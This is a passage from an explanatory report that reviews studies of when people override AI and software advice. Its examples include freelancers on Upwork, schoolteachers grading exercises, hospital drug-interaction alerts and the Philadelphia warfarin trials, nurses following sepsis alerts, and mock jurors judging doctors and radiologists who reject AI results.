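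In a follow-up study, *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) repeated the task in a real job. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, and told them that a human resources specialist's ratings would help decide who returned at double the pay. In one group, the specialist would see only each worker's accuracy, while in the others the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in those other groups switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%.

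They did this even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling some of them that the specialist had heard about their good track record made no difference. Their fear may have been realistic. When rehired workers rated one another, they treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though their own earnings depended on favouring accurate partners.

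The extra overrides were no better chosen than random ones. In the data from workers whose switching was private, Almog reversed 14% of the switches at random. These workers' average gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switching was visible.

Social pressure can push reviewers either way, depending on what they expect observers to disapprove of. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model fears being blamed if she contradicts an algorithm and is wrong, so she overrides too little. The freelancers feared looking unsure of their own judgement, so they overrode too much. An office that publishes each reviewer's override rate to prove that people are paying attention might get more overrides and worse decisions.

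### When the effort is the same

Reviewers can leave errors uncorrected even when correcting them takes no extra work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 if four answers were right and 2 if only one was. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

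Labelling a proposed mark as the AI's rather than a colleague's made teachers correct less of the error in it, but only when the mark was too low. In that case, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one under the colleague label and 1.58 points away under the AI label. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the gap, which is 22% of the colleague average. When the proposed mark was too high, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for the AI, and the difference was not significant.

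Goulas and colleagues explain most of this by how competent and responsible the teachers thought the grader was. That explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers answered the questions about the grader after they had given their marks, and the findings on competence are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the mark was too low or too high, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence when the mark was too low.

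The effect of the label on harsh marks was clear only among teachers who were under 51 or who rated themselves highly on technology, though the differences between these groups and the others are uncertain. This is at least consistent with the emissions study, where people who liked AI missed more errors.

On average, teachers in every group gave marks more than a point away from the fair mark, even with the answers already checked for them. A missed error is therefore poor evidence that correcting it took a lot of effort. To find out whether friction is responsible, researchers have to compare people who need different amounts of effort to override the AI.

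### From short tasks to professional review

The experiments differ in which option carried the extra cost and in what participants had at stake:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Option with the extra cost | Participants' stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | Rejecting: find and enter the right value | £1.95 fee, plus a possible £0.75 for half of them |
| Tao and colleagues | 129 students | Both: write a reason | Ungraded class exercise |
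| Holstein and colleagues | 180 online participants | Accepting: lose a possible bonus | £1 fee, plus up to £1.80 |
| Almog, video call | 220 online participants | Accepting: possible embarrassment | $7 fee, plus a possible $5 |
| Almog, freelancers | 450 hired workers | Accepting: possible loss of a good rating | $10 fee, plus a chance of a $20 job |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Neither | €0.50 to charity |

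The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the experiments are good evidence that small amounts of extra effort change what reviewers do. They are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be at work. The emissions task took most people roughly ten minutes. Beck and colleagues point out that typing in corrections might start to feel more burdensome over a longer session, which would lead people to miss more errors.

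Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect. A radiologist who misses a tumour has far more to regret than someone who misreads an emissions table, so a minute of extra work should matter less to her. But she may also face a complaint or a lawsuit if she overrides the system and is wrong. Almog's two studies give a little evidence on this, since accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points both when a stranger was watching and when a future job depended on the rating. However, both studies used nearly the same task, and neither put anyone else at risk.

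Errors were also far more common than would be the case in most systems that organisations choose to use. Four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong, as were half of the writing suggestions and all of the proposed marks. Tao and colleagues warn readers to rely only on the difference between their groups, not on the acceptance rates themselves. Even that difference may not hold for more accurate systems, because a reviewer who finds one error in fifty outputs has less reason to keep looking than a student who finds one in every two.

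Professionals may also err differently from students or online workers. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) found that access to AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Making it harder to override might help people who trust themselves too much, but it would do harm among reviewers who already accept nearly everything. An employer therefore needs to know which way its own reviewers tend to err before it adopts a remedy from a study of students or online workers.

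Short experiments are least informative about habit. Some of the students reused the same stock reason within a single class. A reviewer who has to give reasons every day for a year has far more time to learn which phrases the form will accept.

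## What happened when hospitals made warnings harder to dismiss?

Many hospital clinicians order drugs through software that warns about possible mistakes, and they have dismissed its warnings day after day for years. Researchers have randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of warning, read patients' charts to judge whether dismissals were right, and counted millions of dismissals in system logs.

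Most of this software applies fixed rules rather than machine learning. For instance, it warns the prescriber when a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. A doctor can look up such a rule, unlike a risk score that a program has learned from past records. The evidence on effort should still apply to newer systems, since a required phone call takes just as long with either kind of program. The evidence on how often the warnings are right applies much less well.

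### From a notice to a block

After a prescriber selects a drug and dose, the software compares the order with the patient's record, which lists current drugs, allergies and sometimes test results. If the order matches a rule, the software shows a warning before the order goes through.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied a system with about 5,000 drug interaction rules in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Less serious interactions produced a passive notice that did not interrupt the clinician. Interactions likely to cause serious injury produced a soft stop, which required the clinician to either cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. Life-threatening interactions produced a hard stop, which the clinician could get past only by discontinuing the interacting drug.

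Definitions of a hard stop vary between papers. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines it as any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include the soft stops in the Harvard practices. Two hospitals that both report using "hard stops" may therefore have demanded very different amounts of effort from clinicians, so what clinicians had to do matters more than the label.

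### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites an older review that put override rates for drug-safety alerts at 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies.

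Override rates in newer papers are no lower. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between 2015 and 2017. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) still describes override rates above 90%.

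These override rates don't by themselves show that clinicians are ignoring useful warnings, because many warnings aren't clinically relevant. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review of evidence up to April 2023, cites an earlier review in which the share of clinically relevant alerts ranged from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. If 30% of alerts are relevant, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override 70%.

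Some irrelevant warnings come from how the software processes orders. A doctor in Riyadh prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had to combine tablets of different strengths. The software could then warn her several times that she was ordering the same drug twice. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts at the two hospitals, and inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug.

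Clinicians in the practices studied by Slight and colleagues overrode 60% of the soft stops for interacting drugs, even though the hospitals had already cut back on false alarms. To find out how many overrides were justified, the researchers read the charts for eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

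The share of overrides judged "appropriate" depends a good deal on who sets the criteria. Poly and colleagues list another outpatient study that covered the same three years and found the same 60% override rate for interaction alerts, but its researchers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The share can change depending on whether a promise to monitor the patient is enough. Clinicians in the Harvard practices most often chose the reason "Will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason and found the monitoring in only 43. Of all 496 overrides, 214 (43%) were acceptable in principle and had a chart that supported the clinician's reason.

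In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate. Their sample had similar numbers of most types of alert, so it underrepresented the common duplicate warnings. Weighted by how often clinicians overrode each type, the share judged appropriate would be about 87%.

The pharmacists were most critical of overrides of allergy warnings. They approved 62% of the overrides in one category and 43% in another, though with only 37 cases in each. On average, the software showed more than 300 other alerts for every allergy alert, so a doctor could easily dismiss an allergy alert by reflex. But clinicians overrode only 49% of "new drug allergy" alerts, compared with 95% of duplicate warnings, which again suggests that they were reading at least some of the alerts.

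Both chart reviews started from overrides, so they could not count cases in which a clinician heeded a wrong warning and the patient went without a drug they needed. A block makes such cases more likely, and a hospital that audits only its overrides will not find them.

### Two trials in Philadelphia

Brian Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania ran two randomised trials that differed greatly in how hard it was to override a warning. Both began in the university's hospitals in August 2006 and concerned warfarin, which can cause dangerous bleeding when patients take it with certain other drugs.

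One trial tested a warning about combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions with proven consequences. The researchers divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. When clinicians in one group ordered the combination, they saw a pop-up message that the software could not process the order.

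HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press report on the trial, describes two ways to get past the block. The prescriber could state on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. For any other purpose, the prescriber had to leave the ordering system and phone a pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls the block a "nearly hard stop" with a "deliberately inconvenient" way through.

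In the other group, pharmacists phoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs, as was already the practice at the hospitals. Prescribers in both groups could therefore end up discussing the order with a pharmacist, but those in the blocked group had to make the call themselves.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the other group (20 of 148). The block halved the override rate, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

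The hospital's ethics board then stopped the trial. Four patients in the blocked group had gone without a drug they needed immediately, two without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. Penn Medicine states that none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously help that withholding it from the other group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial to start on condition that someone monitored patients for harm, which it expected to find among those whose doctors did not have the block.

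The 44-point difference between the groups amounts to about 85 of the 194 blocked orders. Whether stopping those orders was worth four delays depends on how many would have led to bleeding, but the main measure only counted reorders. It also could not distinguish a doctor who had decided against the order from one who was still trying to reach the pharmacist after ten minutes, so some orders that appeared to have been stopped may only have been delayed.

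Overriding the warning took much less effort in the second trial. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a warning about prescribing warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Half of the clinicians saw the commercial software's passive alert, and the others saw a new alert that required a response. According to the trial's registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason to override the new alert. The researchers predicted that this would make them significantly less likely to prescribe the combination.

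It did not. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the new alerts and 28% of the passive ones.

| | Warfarin with the antibiotic | Warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1,981 | 1,963 |
| Period | August 2006 to February 2007 | August 2006 to December 2007 |
| What an override took | Entering one set purpose, or phoning a pharmacist | Pausing and entering a reason |
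| Comparison group | Calls from pharmacists | Passive alert |
| Desired responses with the new alert | 57.2% | 25% |
| Desired responses in the comparison group | 13.5% | 28% |
| Result | Large effect; ended early after four delays in treatment | No detectable effect |

The simplest explanation is how much effort an override takes. In the threshold model, typing a few words raises k slightly, which changes only the decisions that were already close. Phoning a pharmacist mid-shift raises k much more, and a prescriber with a mild preference for the combination may well give it up.

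The drugs also differed, and prescribers may have taken the antibiotic interaction more seriously. The comparison groups give some reason to doubt that, since clinicians there gave the desired response less often for the antibiotic than for the painkillers. But one comparison group got phone calls and the other got passive alerts, so comparisons between the two trials are tentative. The second result is also imprecise. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of the block.

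A second feature of the block probably contributed to the delays. Its designers exempted the one good reason they had foreseen for prescribing the two drugs together, but clinicians with any other good reason had to make a phone call. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, Strom told Penn Medicine, and sometimes they needed both.

### Blocks and warnings elsewhere

A block is safer when complying with it unnecessarily does the patient little harm. AHRQ cites a study of cancer clinics whose software blocked chemotherapy until the patient was tested for hepatitis B. With the hard stop, 99.3% of patients were tested, compared with 40.2% without it. Preventive treatment rose from 39.2% to 95.8%, and severe flare-ups of liver disease became less common. A mistaken stop meant one unnecessary blood test, whereas in Philadelphia, complying with a mistaken block left a patient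 without a drug.

Researchers who reviewed the literature on hard stops in 2018 thought the stops had an important role but wanted hospitals to assess possible harms and involve users throughout the design, TechTarget reported. They warned that stops not tested with users were more likely to have unintended consequences. One study they covered attributed clinicians' acceptance of its hard stops to how rarely they appeared. A later review of blood-thinner prescribing, which AHRQ also cites, concluded that hard stops outperform alerts that clinicians only have to acknowledge. This may partly reflect the Philadelphia trials, since warfarin is a blood thinner.

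The most recent broad review, by Bell and colleagues, covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Improvements were less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time (50 of 56).

Bell and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the studies they reviewed. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes in prescribing, and only two of the 13 trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. The review lists the near-hard stop in Philadelphia as a success for prescribing but not for patient outcomes.

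A more basic limit of the review for the question of friction is that most of its studies test whether having a warning helps, not whether making it harder to dismiss helps. Bell and colleagues think that alerts that interrupt the clinician probably work better than passive ones, and note that only the interrupting kind has support from randomised trials. But Strom's painkiller trial compared the two directly, and the interrupting alert did no better.

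Reviews with a different scope are less favourable. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (2025) covers attempts to stop clinicians from ordering tests and treatments of little use, and reports favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts. AHRQ concludes with moderate certainty that decision support for prescribing reduces medication errors, and with low certainty that it reduces harm from drugs. It could not estimate the net benefit, because researchers have mostly measured benefits and harms in separate studies.

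AHRQ also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on early successes. The leading hospitals of the 1990s and 2000s wrote their own software and could adjust each warning to their own patients. Most hospitals now buy decision support from vendors, and it fits local practice less closely. Warnings that are hard to override do more harm when they fit less well.

### Asking for a reason

Many soft stops require a reason, as Strom's second alert did. In the Riyadh logs, this happened thousands of times a day. Doctors who overrode an alert had to pick an entry from a menu and could then type an explanation. In 43% of overrides, the entry was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert. In another 38%, it was "No Overridden Reason Selected".

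Doctors typed something in 13,461 of the 4.2 million overrides, or less than 1%. About 9,000 of these entries (68%) were nonsense, such as a single "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few were informative, including one explaining that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times. Others gave only a senior doctor's instruction as the reason, which has more to do with hierarchy than with the software.

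A doctor who gives no explanation for an override may still have had a reason. In the Harvard practices, clinicians chose "Other" without explaining in 80 of the 496 overrides, and Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. A recorded reason also proves little, as the promises to monitor patients showed. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians override well will learn more from reviewing a small sample of charts than from counting millions of menu choices.

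### Reasons that colleagues can read

Some researchers have tried to make the reason matter by giving it an audience. Their test case was antibiotics for colds and similar infections, most of which come from viruses that antibiotics cannot treat. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, describe how the method, called accountable justification, works:

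1. The clinician starts to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection.
2. An alert summarises the treatment guideline and asks for a written justification.
3. The alert explains that the justification will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it.
4. If the clinician writes nothing, the record will state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
5. If the clinician cancels the order, nothing appears in the record.

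Typing a reason takes no longer than it does in an ordinary reason box, but overriding the warning can now hurt the clinician's reputation, even if they leave the box empty.

Persell and colleagues tested required justifications in a pilot at one Chicago clinic, along with suggested alternatives to antibiotics and a monthly email that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the clinic's best performers. Among the 28 clinicians, antibiotic prescribing for infections that did not call for it fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. But it fell about as far among those who did not have to justify their prescriptions. The researchers suspect that clinicians prescribed more carefully because they knew they were in a study, or picked up new habits from one another. The pilot could also have missed a real effect, because it had so few participants and there was so little inappropriate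 prescribing left to prevent.

The main trial, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, was much larger, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles over 18 months. Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. It fell significantly further among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions and among those who received the comparison emails. When the intervention ended, the rate was 6.1% in the justification group and 14.2% in the control group.

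The effort of entering a reason can't easily explain why this result differs from the painkiller trial's. The obvious difference is who could read the reason, and the designers expected that to matter. But all the clinicians in the antibiotic trial also received training in the guidelines, and a doctor gives up less by withholding an antibiotic from someone with a cold than by withholding pain relief. To isolate the effect of the audience, a trial would have to vary only who could read the reason.

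The researchers followed the practices for another year after switching the prompts off. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while the control group continued to improve slowly, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. Eighteen months of friction had left less of a lasting habit than one might have hoped, so a hospital that prompts its doctors for a while and then stops may lose much of the benefit. The result is mildly encouraging for an organisation that wants to undo the effects of excessive friction, because it suggests that people notice when an override becomes easier.

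The effect of the emails faded less. The prescribing rate in that group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and remained significantly below the control group's. The emails had added no step to an individual prescription, so stopping them did not make prescribing easier. The researchers also suggest that the clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. However, all the practices had volunteered, and nobody knows what happened after the first year.

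Persell and colleagues planned to review the records of patients who came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection, to see whether any had gone without an antibiotic that might have helped. Many alert studies omit this precaution. An organisation that makes overriding harder needs a similar check, because the people it deters will seldom report the overrides they did not make.

### Adding a learned risk score

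*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a current trial that brings machine learning into this research. The trial covers 181 primary care practices of UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh. Each week, a model estimates patients' risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months, and the software flags those whose risk exceeds a set threshold.

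Existing rules are poor at identifying such patients. In data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, a common rule based on high doses missed 70% to 90% of the people who went on to overdose. The researchers' algorithms placed more than 90% of overdoses in their top risk groups. If the new score is as accurate in practice, its warnings will deserve more attention than most of those in the Riyadh logs.

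Practices in one group carry on as usual. In a second group, clinicians see a passive flag on the patient's record. In the third, they see the flag and get prompts. One prompt is for prescribing naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, with "yes" already selected. Others are for entering a brief justification when a clinician starts a flagged patient on opioids, orders a high dose, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make opioids more dangerous.

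Clinicians can easily dismiss or postpone these prompts. A dismissed prompt returns at the next visit where the same situation arises, but a written justification turns it off for three months, so a clinician who expects to see the patient often saves effort by writing one. Unless someone reads the entries, typing nonsense such as "Gjgfh" could have the same effect.

The trial has no results yet, but the researchers expect to report them by mid-2027. Between March and May 2025, they enrolled the 798 patients for their main analysis. They will score each patient's treatment from 0 to 3, with one point each for having naloxone, avoiding high doses and avoiding the combination with benzodiazepines. Overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the prompts prevent them.

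One group sees only the flag, so the researchers can compare information alone with information plus friction. However, they chose the size of the trial to detect a difference between the prompts and usual care, and they expect the flag alone to account for part of that difference. They assumed, for example, that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag, and 20.7% with both the flag and the prompts. The trial could therefore show that the flag and prompts work together without showing how much the request for a reason contributed, particularly because the naloxone prompt works by making the recommended choice easier.

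## Why do nurses and doctors follow a system they think is wrong?

The hospital trials of drug alerts tested friction that designers had built into a screen, but clinicians also face pressure from other people. A senior colleague may have told them to act on the alert, their employer may discipline them for ignoring it, or a patient may sue. Most of the evidence on hierarchy and discipline comes from staff who spoke to reporters. The evidence on lawsuits comes mainly from experiments in which volunteers judged invented cases.

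### How an alert becomes an order

*AI enters the exam room*, an article in Scientific American, includes an account from Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in his hospital's emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.

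A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case but said it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

The software had only predicted that the woman might have sepsis. The protocol called for a treatment when the software made that prediction, and the charge nurse told Hart to give it. Hart could not override the software without disobeying a colleague, whereas a doctor who dismisses a drug warning usually does not have to argue with anyone.

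Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, although she believed it was wrong. She described the case to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023, and *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises it. Beebe was sure that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

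UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. The hospital said that nurses who strongly disagree with a protocol should use their judgement and contact the doctor, and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they blatantly breach standards of care.

The nurse calls a doctor in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether she must and on what happens to her if she is wrong. In the threshold model, a reviewer's decision depends on how burdensome or risky she expects an override to be, so a lenient policy makes no difference to a nurse who has not heard of it or does not believe it. The call also has a benefit, since a doctor may stop a nurse from dismissing a real case of sepsis.

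Complying also carried very different risks for Beebe's and Hart's patients. Drawing blood does little harm, and untreated sepsis can kill, so even a nurse with nothing to fear from her employer might draw the blood if she wasn't sure the system was wrong. Hart expected the treatment itself to endanger his patient, so it makes sense that he was the one who refused, though two cases cannot establish a pattern.

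A survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United suggests that other nurses face similar restrictions. 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, about 250 in total, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union represents nurses in disputes over this technology, and the survey recorded nurses' beliefs about the rules, which may differ from the actual rules.

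Some nurses comply because they trust the system, so a more lenient discipline policy would not make them more likely to override it. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, said that newer colleagues often believe the algorithm over their own observations.

### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Doctors worry about lawsuits too. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors described the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation and disagreed about who would be liable if the system was wrong. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

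Some legal scholars had predicted instead that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice to give an unusual treatment. Courts ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and the usual treatment is generally the safe choice. On this view, a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from it takes on extra legal risk.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher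 rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides. The average ratings were:

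| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but the differences it reports between groups show that this is a misprint.)

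All four groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. In the 2020 study, the gap was 1.90 points, which reflects a preference for following the AI's advice and a separate preference for the standard dose. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, those who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than those who rejected it (5.77 against 4.55), and the difference was the same among doctors who gave the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

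When the AI recommends the standard dose, the two preferences add up, so rejecting the advice lowers the doctor's score by 1.90 points. When it recommends the unusual dose, they partly cancel out, and rejecting the advice lowers the score by only 0.54. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that this second gap would be small, and in all three later groups it was too small to distinguish from zero. These results therefore give little support to the scholars' fear that the law would deter doctors from following unusual advice.

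The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points in the later US sample, down from 1.90. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern from 2020 held, but the drop would also matter to a hospital lawyer. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two online panels may have differed in other ways.

These ratings apply only to cases in which the patient was harmed. A doctor who rightly rejects bad advice may prevent both the harm and the lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice is dangerous may have good reason to reject it, even if jurors would judge her more harshly for a mistake. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges, the penalty most affects the decisions of doctors who are unsure.

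### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers, led by Michael Bernstein, varied whether an AI system had also analyzed the scans, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

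In the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors were therefore slightly less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist agreed with a wrong AI system than when she worked alone, and much more likely to when she contradicted a correct one.

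Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told about the AI's errors. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when jurors also learned how often the system's negative results were wrong. Bernstein suspects people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

A rough calculation shows how much the jurors' attitude might change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that losing a lawsuit would be 20 times as bad for her as raising a false alarm, and that every missed bleed led to a lawsuit. If jurors found against her 56% of the time, she would do best to clear a scan only when she put the chance of bleeding below about 8%. If they found against her 75% of the time, that limit would fall to about 6%. The AI's finding would change her decision through fear of a lawsuit only on scans between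 those limits. She would be cautious anyway, because a missed bleed would be so much worse for her than a false alarm.

The legal pressure also depends on what the AI reports. A radiologist who overrides an "abnormal" result and declares the scan clear risks missing a disease that the system found, while one who overrides a "normal" result and orders another scan risks little more than an unnecessary test. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to discourage radiologists from overriding "abnormal" results much more than "normal" ones. When they accept a mistaken "abnormal" result, the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

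A later experiment by the same group reused the brain case and changed only how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's correct warning. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. That is close to the 56% who did so in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, although the two groups of jurors are not strictly comparable.

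Reading every scan twice adds little to the effort of overriding in particular, and it would make overriding less risky for the radiologist if real jurors react the same way. The experiment cannot show whether jurors valued the second look or that she had formed her own opinion first. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers used an invented case because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years. Real jurors would also hear opposing experts and debate the verdict with each other.

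### When the AI's result stays on file

All these experiments measured how outsiders judge a clinician. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the prospect of a permanent record changes what radiologists do. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, the researchers gave them results attributed to an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong.

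Before one session, the radiologists learned that the AI's results would stay on file, and before another that nobody would save them. The results themselves were identical, so the only difference was whether a disagreement would leave a trace. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. For the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results, the other five made these errors:

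| Error | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a follow-up after a false "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Ordering no follow-up after a false "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the results raised both error rates by about six percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for the false "abnormal" results (p = 0.03) but not for the false "normal" ones (p = 0.13). The significant difference amounts to only about two decisions out of 40, since five radiologists read eight X-rays each. Wrong AI results had a far larger effect than record-keeping, since errors rose steeply even when the radiologists believed nobody would keep the results. Most of the harm in this study therefore looks like automation bias, and fear of being on record seems to have added a little.

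Bernstein and colleagues attribute the difference to liability, because agreeing with the AI seems safer when a lawyer could later obtain its result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told The Brown Daily Herald (*Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*, 2023) that a hundred correct disagreements would not help a radiologist if the next was wrong, because "That one time is now in the patient's file". The researchers did not ask the radiologists for their reasons. The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them over their answers in the study, so the effect could be larger in practice.

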